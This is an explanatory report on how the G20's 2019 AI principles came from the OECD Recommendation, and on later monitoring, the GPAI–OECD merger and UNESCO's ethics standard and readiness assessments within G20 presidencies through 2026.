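# The G20's AI work and its partners: the OECD, GPAI, UNESCO and the UN

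## How the G20 works, and how an OECD text became its AI principles in 2019

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union discuss the world economy. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and heads of state and government have also met since 2008. Its members produce about 80% of world GDP, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), which looks back on the group's first full round of presidencies. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a short set of principles on artificial intelligence (AI). Almost all of the wording came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and eight of the G20's 19 countries are not OECD members.

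### The working parts

The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. One member holds the presidency for a year, chairing the group, setting the agenda and deciding which guest countries and outside organisations to invite. The work is split between the Finance Track, for finance ministries and central banks, and the Sherpa Track, which covers AI. Sherpas are the leaders' personal envoys, who negotiate through the year. Working groups of officials do the detailed work on both tracks. There were 21 groups in 2025. Under the US presidency in 2026 there are four, according to *The G20*, a guide by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). Until 2025 most AI business went through the Digital Economy Working Group, which China convened as a task force in 2016 and Italy made a working group in 2021.

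Working groups send text to ministers, and what the ministers agree may go to the leaders for their annual declaration. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can remove a sentence from the text. The agreed text is not binding. When the South African presidency surveyed members in 2025, 35% thought the G20 had not been effective at implementing its earlier commitments.

The G20 presidency has no secretariat, so it usually turns to knowledge partners, which are international organisations it invites to supply a working group with drafts, data and reports. These partners have no vote. The OECD says that, at the presidency's invitation, it writes analytical reports, monitors G20 commitments and contributes to particular policy texts. Because the presidency changes every year and the organisations stay, they also preserve knowledge of the group's earlier work. Three quarters of the members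 in the South African survey agreed that international organisations had been effective monitors, though the OECD was one of three knowledge partners that helped prepare that review.

Four organisations recur in the G20's work on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, mostly high-income market democracies, and 11 of them belong to the G20. Governments founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020 and joined it to the OECD's AI work in 2024. By the OECD's count, GPAI covers 44 jurisdictions, which are the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has nearly every state as a member and adopted its own standard on AI ethics in 2021. The United Nations itself, with 193 member states, later set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

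### What the verbs mean

No G20 text is enforceable, so much depends on the verb members use when they refer to a document. No rulebook defines these verbs, but usage is fairly steady. Endorsing a document means adopting it as one's own. Welcoming it means approving of it with less commitment. Taking note of it means only recording that it exists, so even a member that dislikes the contents can accept that wording. In June 2019, for example, G20 ministers took note of proposals from the B20, the G20's business group, "while recognizing different national views on these proposals".

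Summaries of G20 texts often use stronger verbs than the originals. According to the South African review, leaders endorsed a set of principles on protecting children online at the 2021 Rome summit. The declaration, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) reproduces in *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the weaker "acknowledge". Summaries also strengthen the verb the G20 used for its AI principles, and there the difference is larger.

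### Writing the text at the OECD

Japan chaired the G7, the smaller group of rich democracies, in 2016 and brought its technology ministers a draft list of eight principles for AI research and development, including transparency, controllability, safety and accountability. Japan then encouraged the OECD to study AI and hold conferences on it. Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, recalled this in November 2019 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference (session transcript, *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

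In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group to work out what such principles should cover. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then in Dubai. The committee turned the group's output into a draft, approved it at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019 and sent it to the OECD Council, which adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment, not a legally binding one, and the OECD expects the governments that sign up to it, called adherents, to do their best to carry it out.

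The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group, which was chaired by Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister. Most of the others came from OECD governments, the European Commission, companies such as IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, trade unions, universities and civil society. Four represented countries outside the OECD: two Russians (one from the economic development ministry, one from a research institute), an official from Singapore and an adviser to the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. UNESCO sent an assistant director-general. Nobody on the list represented China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Argentina or Brazil, which are seven of the eight G20 countries outside the OECD.

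Argentina and Brazil were among six non-members that adopted the text alongside the OECD's then 36 members, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. The other four were Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Six G20 countries did not adopt the text, and their only connection to it was Russia's two seats in the expert group.

### From Tsukuba to Osaka

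Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. Yoichi Iida, an official in its communications ministry, chaired the Digital Economy Task Force, which prepared wording for the ministers and the leaders, according to GPAI's short biography *Yoichi Iida*. By November he was also the incoming chair of the OECD committee that had drafted the Recommendation. The same government and some of the same people were involved in the text at every stage.

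As G20 trade and digital ministers gathered in Tsukuba on 8 June, The Japan Times (2019) reported that AI had not been on the G20's agenda before and that it was still unclear whether the ministers would agree on the OECD's principles. They agreed on them in their statement of 9 June, 18 days after the OECD had adopted its own text.

The G20 (2019) ministerial statement has an annex titled "G20 AI Principles", with two sections like the OECD original. In the annex's opening line, the G20 "supports" the principles in Section 1, which concern anyone who builds or runs AI systems, but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, which advise governments on their own conduct.

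| Item | Heading in the OECD and G20 texts, 2019 | G20 ministers, June 2019 | OECD heading since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Supported | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Supported | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values (naming fairness and privacy) |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Supported | Unchanged |
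| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Supported | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Accountability | Supported | Unchanged |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Noted | Unchanged |
| 2.2 | Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | Noted | Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | Noted | Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI |
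| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Noted | Unchanged |
| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Noted | Unchanged |

On 29 June, in Osaka, the leaders committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed "the non-binding ...", in a declaration that the G20 (2024) later republished. They welcomed the principles as a whole, without repeating the ministers' distinction between the two sections. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists the human-centred approach as a summit commitment and puts the welcoming clause in square brackets, apparently as context.

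The G20's texts do not use the verb "endorse", but some looser accounts do. One appeared on 24 June, before the leaders met. Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a lawyer's note, describes the ministers as endorsing both the OECD's principles and its recommendations. The OECD's own timeline describes the leaders as endorsing the G20 principles.

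### How close the two texts are

At the November conference, Perset called the G20's principles "similar" to the OECD's. Iida corrected her: "actually, they are identical." He was right about the ten items themselves, apart from American spelling and some punctuation.

The G20 annex differs from the OECD Recommendation in omitting text that surrounds the principles. It has no preamble and none of the Recommendation's five definitions, which include "AI system" and "AI actors". The G20 therefore supports the principle that AI actors should be accountable without having agreed who they are. The annex also omits the clauses in which the OECD recommends that adherents implement the principles, and the instruction to an OECD committee to report on implementation after five years.

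G20 ministers added a small emphasis of their own to the Section 2 recommendations. The OECD asks governments to apply these with special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises. In the body of their statement, the ministers described them as guidance "for consideration by policy makers", with special attention to international cooperation and to the inclusion of developing countries and underrepresented populations.

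The principle on transparency and explainability shows how specific the shared wording is. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and it turns an applicant down. Under item 1.3 of both 2019 texts, the bank should disclose enough for people in general to understand such systems, make the applicant aware that an AI system was involved, and enable her to understand the outcome. Because the outcome went against her, the bank should also enable her to challenge it, based on "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind the decision. The information should be appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. A bank that wanted to disclose very little could cite that qualification, and neither text appoints anyone to decide whether it had disclosed enough.

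### Why governments outside the OECD accepted it

The best account of the bargaining is Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019), which drew on participants' accounts a few weeks after the Osaka summit. An earlier draft of the G20 statement described its principles as "based on" the OECD's work, but the final text used "drawn from". G20 members outside the OECD, such as China and Russia, did not want to appear to endorse its statement, and the looser phrase let them agree to the wording without deferring to the OECD. Meanwhile, senior Japanese officials travelled between capitals to collect support. It helped that governments saw the OECD as a fairly neutral, expert place to discuss new technology.

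The content also helped. In the same account, the United States and China favored economic growth and national autonomy, while the European Union and Canada pushed for privacy and international coordination. A general, voluntary text that was friendly to innovation gave each of them something. The split between supporting and noting probably made agreement even easier. Under item 2.5, governments would work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", which would have been awkward for China or Russia to support outright, though no published record gives the reasons for the split.

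A dispute over data at the same summit suggests the limit of what members would agree to. Japan also wanted agreement on letting data flow freely across borders. The Japan Times (2019) reported that India, South Africa and China were sceptical of the proposal or opposed it outright, because they have their own data rules and want to keep control of them. The G20 settled for language that defers to domestic law. The AI principles threatened no member's existing laws, so they were easy to accept, and a government's acceptance of them does little to predict how it will behave. Five months after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had approved the same declaration, Robert Strayer of the US State Department praised the principles at the Internet Governance Forum as an expression of democratic values, and accused China of using facial recognition to pick out people for detention camps.

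### The objection about authorship

Critics can point out that a group of mostly rich countries wrote the text, and that the rest of the G20 first saw it when it was more or less finished. The OECD conceded part of this early on, when Perset showed a map of the countries that had accepted either set of principles and said it demonstrated the need to reach out to regions "such as Africa, which have not been closely involved in the process yet". South Africa was then the only African member of the G20.

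The OECD also replies that the process was open. More than 50 experts from government, business, unions and civil society took part, with Russia and UNESCO represented, and any country may adhere to the Recommendation without joining the OECD. This is a fair answer to the charge of exclusivity but a weaker one to the charge about authorship, because a country that adheres signs a finished text. The committee that drafted the Recommendation and the Council that adopted it are both OECD bodies. Countries outside the OECD had real power only at the G20 stage, where any member could have blocked consensus. As far as the published texts show, they used it to change the framing (the phrase "drawn from", the weaker verb for Section 2, perhaps the mention of developing countries) and left the ten items unchanged.

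It is harder to tell how much they minded. Of the 21 members, 20 answered the 2025 survey, and 15 of those named the AI principles as a milestone achievement of the G20's digital work. Two said that the principles, together with Japan's idea on data flows, had influenced national policies. Even if the 15 included the European Union and all 11 OECD countries, at least three other members also chose the principles, so the objection has not turned into a general rejection of the text.

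### One text revised, the other left alone

The OECD has revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) twice, and the current text describes both revisions. In November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that work towards "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new one covers systems that pursue "explicit or implicit objectives" and infer from their input how to generate outputs, and it adds "content" to the list of outputs. This addition makes clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, which produces text and images. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition in laws or guidance. The change did not formally affect the G20's principles, which have never included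 a definition of an AI system.

The OECD revised the Recommendation more extensively on 3 May 2024. Its report to the Council on the first five years (OECD, 2024) had found the Recommendation still relevant but in need of updating, partly because of generative AI. The OECD added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability, and a safety provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also moved risk management and traceability from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

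The revised item 1.3 also changes what the bank should tell the rejected loan applicant. The bank should now explain what its system can and cannot do as well, and give the plain-language account of data, factors and logic to everyone affected by a decision, but only "where feasible and useful". The G20's version limits the account to people whom a decision has harmed and does not include that condition.

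There is no sign that the G20 has ever revised its AI principles. It copied the OECD's wording in 2019 instead of referring to the Recommendation as amended from time to time, so later OECD changes do not carry over. Leaders returned to the principles in later years but did not change the wording. In 2020 they took note of a collection of national policies to advance the principles, and in 2021 they promised to "advance the implementation". When ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, the G20 innovation statement acknowledged "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". The AI Prosperity Objectives (G20, 2026), which were issued at the same meeting and cover skills and training, also acknowledged the principles. Neither document mentions the OECD's revisions. G20 members that adhere to the Recommendation have therefore accepted two versions of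 the principles, while those that have never adhered have accepted only the 2019 wording.

The ministers in Chapel Hill also agreed on a separate list, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It covers emerging technologies in general, from research funding to regulation, and does not mention the 2019 principles or the OECD. The leaders are due to take it up for formal adoption at their summit in Florida in December 2026, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

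## OECD monitoring and the merger with GPAI, 2020 to 2026

The G20's 2019 text does not make anyone responsible for reporting on implementation. The OECD has done most of the tracking since then, through a public database called OECD.AI. Since July 2024, the OECD has worked on AI in partnership with GPAI, whose members include India but not China, Indonesia, Russia or South Africa.

### What goes into OECD.AI

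The OECD launched OECD.AI in February 2020. Twice a year it invites a national contact point, an official in each participating government, to report new AI policies through a survey with fields for a description, the budget and the target groups. A working party made up mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy oversees the OECD's work in this area. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the five-year review that the OECD (2024) sent to its Council. Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them.

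The OECD has since replaced the database with a Policy Navigator, which it says covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. Some of the apparent growth in coverage may come from counting international organisations.

The Navigator's entry about itself, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), shows the format. A contact point added it in July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it in December. It lists the initiative's category, type, status (active), start year (2019) and legal force (non-binding), but the overview field reads "To be determined". An entry like this can show that a government or organisation has announced something, but not whether officials apply the policy or whether it works.

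The number of entries is not a good measure of activity either. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a study of the site, with data in *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* and *Countries Reporting the Most Initiatives to the OECD*. Belgium had listed a research programme begun in 1986, and Australia a 1991 scheme that paid for collaboration between researchers and industry. Other governments left out things they were plainly doing. Many participants in GPAI did not list their participation, for example, though Canada did. A long list may therefore reflect how much a government is doing or only how diligently its contact point reports.

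Governments would have funded AI research and training without the OECD's AI principles, and the OECD's policy database cannot separate those policies from ones that the principles prompted. In its 2024 review, the OECD still took the "wealth of policy initiatives" as a demonstration of adherents' commitment to the principles.

### The 2020 report for the Saudi presidency

As G20 president in 2020, Saudi Arabia asked members for examples of policies that put the G20 AI Principles into effect. The OECD turned the answers into a background report for the Digital Economy Task Force, which used it to compile the collection of policies that leaders noted that November.

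The survey's two questions followed the ministers' 2019 distinction between principles and recommendations. One asked for up to two policies that supported the five principles in Section 1, and the other for up to two that followed the recommendations in Section 2. Seventeen of the 19 G20 countries replied, along with the EU and four guests (Singapore, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates). The OECD used entries from OECD.AI for India and had no information on South Africa. It placed each policy under the principle that the responding government had indicated. If the government had not indicated one, the OECD chose one based on the policy's main features.

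The OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020) found that few policies focused mainly on robustness, security and safety, or on accountability. Many more focused on inclusive growth or human-centred values, and a significant number were about research and development. Most of the policies were very recent, and the OECD saw plenty of room for governments to plan from the start how they would evaluate them. Each government picked its own examples, so the report can't show the true balance of policy in any country, but it does show that few governments chose work on safety when they were free to present their best work.

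The OECD listed Argentina's National Plan for AI under inclusive growth, although the plan was still "pending implementation" and the science ministry had so far only requested a line for it in the 2020 budget. The plan, created in 2019 to guide policy until 2030, proposed an ethics committee, standards for database design, and agreements with cloud providers to support AI in ten institutions. The OECD saw "clear synergies" between the plan and both halves of the G20 text. Brazil's strategy, the next entry, was still out for public consultation.

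The OECD had already been writing digital papers for G20 presidencies. According to its *Digitalisation and Innovation*, it supplied *Key Issues for Digital Transformation in the G20* in 2017. Under Italy's presidency in 2021, the digital ministers' declaration (G20 (2021)) included another set of policy examples, this one on helping small firms and start-ups adopt AI. The OECD's own larger stocktakes, in 2021 and 2023, examined how governments were applying its version of the principles.

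### Who has signed, and whom the OECD reviews

Fourteen of the G20's 19 countries now adhere to the OECD Recommendation: the 11 OECD members, Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia signed in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa were not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023, and there is no sign that any of them has joined since.

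The OECD formally reviews adherents to its AI Principles. Its 2024 report to the Council covered their strategies, laws and difficulties, principle by principle, and found that 41 of the 46 had a national AI strategy. The review relied largely on governments' own accounts. The OECD sent a questionnaire to national delegates in December 2023, and the published charts on generative AI draw on 17 responses for its opportunities and only seven for its risks. The most common difficulty was turning general principles into practical measures. Some adherents asked the OECD for a proper mechanism to monitor progress, with benchmarks and case studies.

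No body formally reviews the G20 AI Principles. The OECD database covers some countries that have accepted only the G20 version, but no committee has to examine their record or report on it to G20 leaders. This is not unusual for the G20. The G20 Research Group (2025) found that very few of the commitments made at the 2025 summit included any obligation to monitor or report.

### Compliance scores from Toronto

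The nearest substitute comes from the same G20 Research Group, which has graded members on selected summit commitments since 2009. For the 2021 Rome summit it worked with a Russian state academy, whose analyst led the AI chapter. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) describes the method. The teams selected 21 of the 225 commitments and searched public information for what each member did over the following year. They scored each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for failure, then converted the average score *S* into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1).

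One of the 21 was the promise to advance implementation of the G20 AI Principles with small firms in mind. Ten members scored +1: Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. South Africa scored −1 and the other nine scored 0, so the average was 0.45, or 73%.

The analysts scored members on Section 2, which is a little odd because ministers had only noted that half and had supported the other. For full marks, a score of +1, a member needed "strong" action in all five areas of Section 2, such as research funding and training, with some of it aimed at small firms. Strong action meant going beyond declarations, for example by spending money or changing the law. A government could score +1 without doing anything about transparency or accountability, which are in the half ministers supported.

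The standard of evidence was also loose. Of the first seven actions that Dawe and colleagues list for Argentina, only one, an education project with the Inter-American Development Bank, mentions AI. The others are grants and subsidies for technology firms, regional hubs and digital services. Argentina's AI plan had been waiting for a budget in 2020, and the country got full marks two years later largely for general technology spending.

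After the 2023 New Delhi summit the score rose from 73% to 100%, but Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed a different promise, to promote international cooperation and further discussions on the governance of AI. Talking was almost enough to comply, because the guidelines accept verbal affirmation as a way of promoting cooperation. The evidence for Argentina includes a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The rise is therefore weak evidence that governments were taking the principles more seriously. For the 2024 Rio summit the group scored no AI commitment at all. The closest commitment it scored, on the transparency of digital platforms, got 79%, according to Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

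### GPAI and the overlap with the OECD

Canada and France founded GPAI to carry out research and pilot projects on AI, alongside the OECD's work on standards and policy. It began on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as members. Twelve of these 15 members belonged to the G20, and India was the only G20 country among them outside the OECD.

GPAI had its own ministers' council and experts, but the OECD hosted its secretariat in Paris under an agreement with Canada and France. Three nationally funded centres supported the experts: CEIMIA in Montreal, Inria in Paris and, later, NICT in Tokyo.

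The OECD also built its own expert network, which had more than 400 members by 2024. GPAI's working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD's six groups included one on data and privacy and one on risk and accountability, and it ran a separate programme on AI and work. Many governments were paying for both. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) cited lower costs and less duplication as reasons to merge, and described the existing arrangement as two separate but overlapping secretariats.

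The agreement for the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed that year. Members therefore extended it by six months and set up a working group, initially of 18 governments. The group proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's executive council chose the joint body on 7 March 2024.

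India was central to GPAI's merger with the OECD. It held the G20 presidency in 2023, when G20 leaders reaffirmed the AI principles in New Delhi. GPAI ministers also issued a declaration in New Delhi that year, promising to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". India then became GPAI's lead chair for 2024, so an Indian minister, Jitin Prasada, presided when members agreed to the merger on 3 July 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). In their 2024 declaration, the ministers referred to the earlier promise of independence and announced the integrated partnership with the OECD (GPAI, 2024).

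### The terms of the merger

The merged GPAI began with 44 member countries. Its members meet as a Plenary at least twice a year to agree the work programme, approve reports and admit new members. Every decision needs consensus, so any member can block a proposal, whether it is India, Senegal or the United States. Ministers meet separately as a Council to give general direction. A steering group prepares decisions but does not make them. Businesses, trade unions, civil society and the three expert centres can speak in the Plenary as observers but cannot vote.

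The two expert networks merged. The centres can still run projects outside the agreed programme, but only under a related brand and after members have had three weeks to comment on the proposal.

The secretariat's money comes mainly from the OECD's core budget. Members outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year, compared with contributions of EUR 54,000 to the old GPAI secretariat. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, and the OECD provides the staff.

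Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, bringing the total to 46 countries. The EU also takes part, and the expert community has passed 500 people. Under the entry rules in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate qualified experts, and pay the annual fee. Existing members must then agree unanimously. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine adhere to the Recommendation but are not in GPAI.

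| G20 members | In the OECD | Adherent to the OECD Recommendation | In GPAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Mexico, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina, Brazil | No | Since 2019 | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Since June 2025 | Since February 2026 |
| India | No | No | Founding member, 2020 |
| China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | No | No | No |
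| European Union | Takes part in its work | Counted separately in the 2024 review | Yes |
| African Union | No | No | No |

### Equal members under OECD rules

The case that non-OECD countries now have an equal seat rests on specific changes as well as on the phrase "equal footing", which recurs throughout the concept note. Before the merger, OECD governments ran the OECD's AI work, and countries such as India had no comparable say in it. Now India, Brazil and Argentina can shape the programme and veto new members. India co-chaired the Plenary for the rest of 2024 and Serbia was due to co-chair it in 2025, although neither belongs to the OECD. Under the note, citizens of every member country would also be able to apply for secretariat jobs. An unnamed member asked for extra wording on equal footing and on control of the budget, and got it.

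However, the OECD controls most of the arrangements around the partnership. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget is ultimately part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt. The OECD Council also controls the Recommendation. If the Council revises it again, India will have no vote on the wording, even though GPAI bases its work on the Recommendation and new applicants have to sign it. Some 38 of the 46 member countries are in the OECD. Members rejected the option of an outside secretariat, although they had little time to build one because the hosting agreement was about to expire for a second time.

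Both descriptions are accurate, because members are equal in deciding what GPAI works on and whom it admits, but not in deciding its founding text or final budget. How much that matters depends on the country. India had already accepted the principles in GPAI's original terms of reference, which copied the OECD's wording, and it kept its seat in 2024 without adhering to the Recommendation. Saudi Arabia had to adhere first, and did so eight months before it was admitted.

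The condition is harder for China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, which would have to adhere to a standard that OECD governments wrote and can rewrite, and then win the consent of every member, including the United States. The OECD (2024) said at the launch that it wanted more developing and emerging economies to join. The two countries that have joined since are Malta, an EU member, and Saudi Arabia, a wealthy oil exporter. The G20's follow-up is weaker, but it is still the forum where all four absent countries have agreed to the 2019 principles.

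## UNESCO's ethics standard and readiness work in the G20, 2021 to 2025

China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa have never adhered to the OECD Recommendation, but all five belong to UNESCO and accepted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* when the General Conference adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021. According to UNESCO, all 193 of its member states adopted the text. The United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. Brazil made UNESCO a main partner in the G20's AI work during its 2024 presidency, as did South Africa in 2025.

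### What UNESCO's text adds

UNESCO's director-general appointed an expert group in March 2020, according to the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts had to work online because of the pandemic, and they had a first version by early May. Member states negotiated the final wording in 2021, which gave governments outside the OECD a chance to change the text while it was still a draft. Most of them had not had that chance with the OECD's AI principles.

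The Recommendation opens with four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies) and ten principles. Several of the principles, such as transparency, accountability and safety, are close to the OECD's. UNESCO's text differs more in the 11 policy areas that follow, where it advises governments on ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

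The OECD's 2019 text had no heading for gender, culture, health or the environment, though the OECD added passages on environmental sustainability in 2024. According to a UNESCO flyer, governments should consider the direct and indirect environmental effects of AI systems and their data infrastructure throughout their life cycle, and reduce the harm.

UNESCO's members also agreed that nobody should use AI systems for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct. According to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, they also agreed that no AI system should have legal personality and that ultimate responsibility must always lie with a human being. A bank could not, for example, blame its software for turning down a loan applicant.

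The UNESCO text is non-binding, so VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* overstated the passage on scoring and surveillance by describing it as an explicit ban. The article also called China's support for the text significant, but a government that watches its citizens closely risks little by accepting a sentence that nobody can enforce. Still, the G20's own statements have not gone even that far. Before the 2021 Rome summit, CAIDP asked the leaders to set "red lines" on social scoring and remote biometric identification, but the AI passage in their declaration contains none.

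### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's main tool for putting the Recommendation into practice is the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government first has to agree to an assessment. A local consultant or research institute, working with UNESCO and national officials, then fills in a long questionnaire covering five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The team provides statistics for some questions and describes laws and institutions for others. It then uses the answers to write a report on the country's strengths and gaps, and the government decides which of the report's recommendations to follow.

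In September 2024, UNESCO (2024) reported that over 60 countries were using its methods, less than a third of its membership. It named seven G20 countries: Saudi Arabia, Mexico and South Africa, which had completed their assessments, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and Türkiye, which were still working on theirs. The list does not include China, the United States or any other G7 country. Most of the leading AI companies are in China and the United States.

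Brazil adapted the method for the whole G20. Its science ministry and UNESCO wrote the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024). They kept UNESCO's five dimensions, added a sixth on national policies and strategies, and asked for more information on who has access to computing power and skilled people. Brazil then invited G20 members and guest countries to answer the questionnaire. The Brazilian Network Information Center (NIC.br), which runs Brazil's internet domain registry, analysed the data, and the team compared the replies with figures from the OECD, the World Bank and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

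The two kinds of evidence work together best on infrastructure, where the analysts could compare a government's description of its plans for computing power with counts of data centres and supercomputers. They had no similar way to check whether officials apply an ethics guideline or enforce a law. Even spending was hard to establish, because few members had detailed ways of measuring how much they spent in total on AI research.

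The team found that most G20 members were building institutions to support AI, and that ethics and safety were becoming central to national strategies. It also found important gaps in data centres, cloud services and computing capacity, and that research papers and patents were heavily concentrated in a few countries. Members needed to introduce or carry out policies on the gender gap and on AI's relationship with the environment. UNESCO's Recommendation had given each of these two subjects its own policy area three years earlier, so adopting it had evidently not been enough to produce the policies.

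Both versions of the method depend on the governments being assessed. UNESCO cannot assess a country without its government's consent, and officials supply much of the information. The summary of results in Brazil's toolkit does not identify countries, so a member with poor results can easily ignore it. The findings are more useful to a government that already wants to know its gaps.

### Brazil's presidency, 2024

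UNESCO was Brazil's knowledge partner for AI. The science ministry held the first public event, a seminar in Brasília, on 17 April 2024, with support from other Brazilian agencies, UNESCO and the G20's business, think-tank and civil society groups. The G20 Digital Economy Working Group's summary of the seminar, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, deals largely with the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies. Speakers pointed out that 80% of data centres were in developed countries, and warned that poorer countries could end up only exporting data. They wanted governments to invest in infrastructure and to keep more control over their own AI systems, which the organisers called digital sovereignty.

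The organisers also wrote that the UNESCO Recommendation "applies to all G20 members". This is imprecise, because the European Union and the African Union are not UNESCO member states and the Recommendation is not binding. No G20 member had to agree to the summary.

Ministers had to agree to the G20 (2024) declaration in Maceió on 13 September. In it they "reaffirm the G20 AI principles and the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI". "Reaffirm" was a strong verb for a document the G20 had not written, and it put the UNESCO text on the same footing as the G20's own principles. The ministers also called for cooperation on skills and research, and for voluntary technology transfer on mutually agreed terms, but they did not adopt the seminar's language of sovereignty and autonomy.

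The ministers were more careful with the papers that Brazil and UNESCO had produced. They welcomed one, on the resources that countries need to develop and use AI, but recorded only that the Brazilian presidency had "presented" the readiness toolkit. Three days later, UNESCO said in a press release that the declaration reaffirmed the Recommendation "and its methodologies", including the readiness assessment, but the ministers had reaffirmed only the Recommendation.

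A third paper, the G20 Digital Economy Working Group's *Mapping AI Adoption for Enhanced Public Services in the G20* (2024), collects members' experience with AI in government and the ways they measure it. Brazil's science ministry, UNESCO and NIC.br also wrote it. It is easy to confuse with a G7 document, OECD and UNESCO's *G7 Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), which the two organisations prepared for Italy's G7 presidency and launched in Como on 15 October, a month after Maceió. The toolkit draws on a questionnaire and compares uses of AI across G7 countries, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD launches G7 toolkit for ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* (2024).

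The ministers committed no money to any of the Brazilian AI papers, and none of the papers appears in the statement that closed the G20's AI work the following year.

### South Africa's presidency, 2025

South Africa kept UNESCO as a partner and extended its role to the finance ministers' agenda for the first time, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO named key partner for G20 in 2025*. South Africa also moved much of the AI work from the Digital Economy Working Group to a temporary Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. At the first meeting, in February, it proposed an AI for Africa initiative, a conference and three workshops.

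The task force ended in Cape Town on 30 September with a Chair's Statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (G20 AI Task Force, 2025). A presidency issues such a statement on its own responsibility, usually when members have not agreed on a negotiated text. The Digital Economy Working Group also ended with a Chair's Statement, while nine other groups and meetings produced negotiated documents. Ministers in Maceió had reaffirmed UNESCO's Recommendation, but the task force's statement only acknowledges it as one of several regional and international initiatives, alongside an annual ITU summit.

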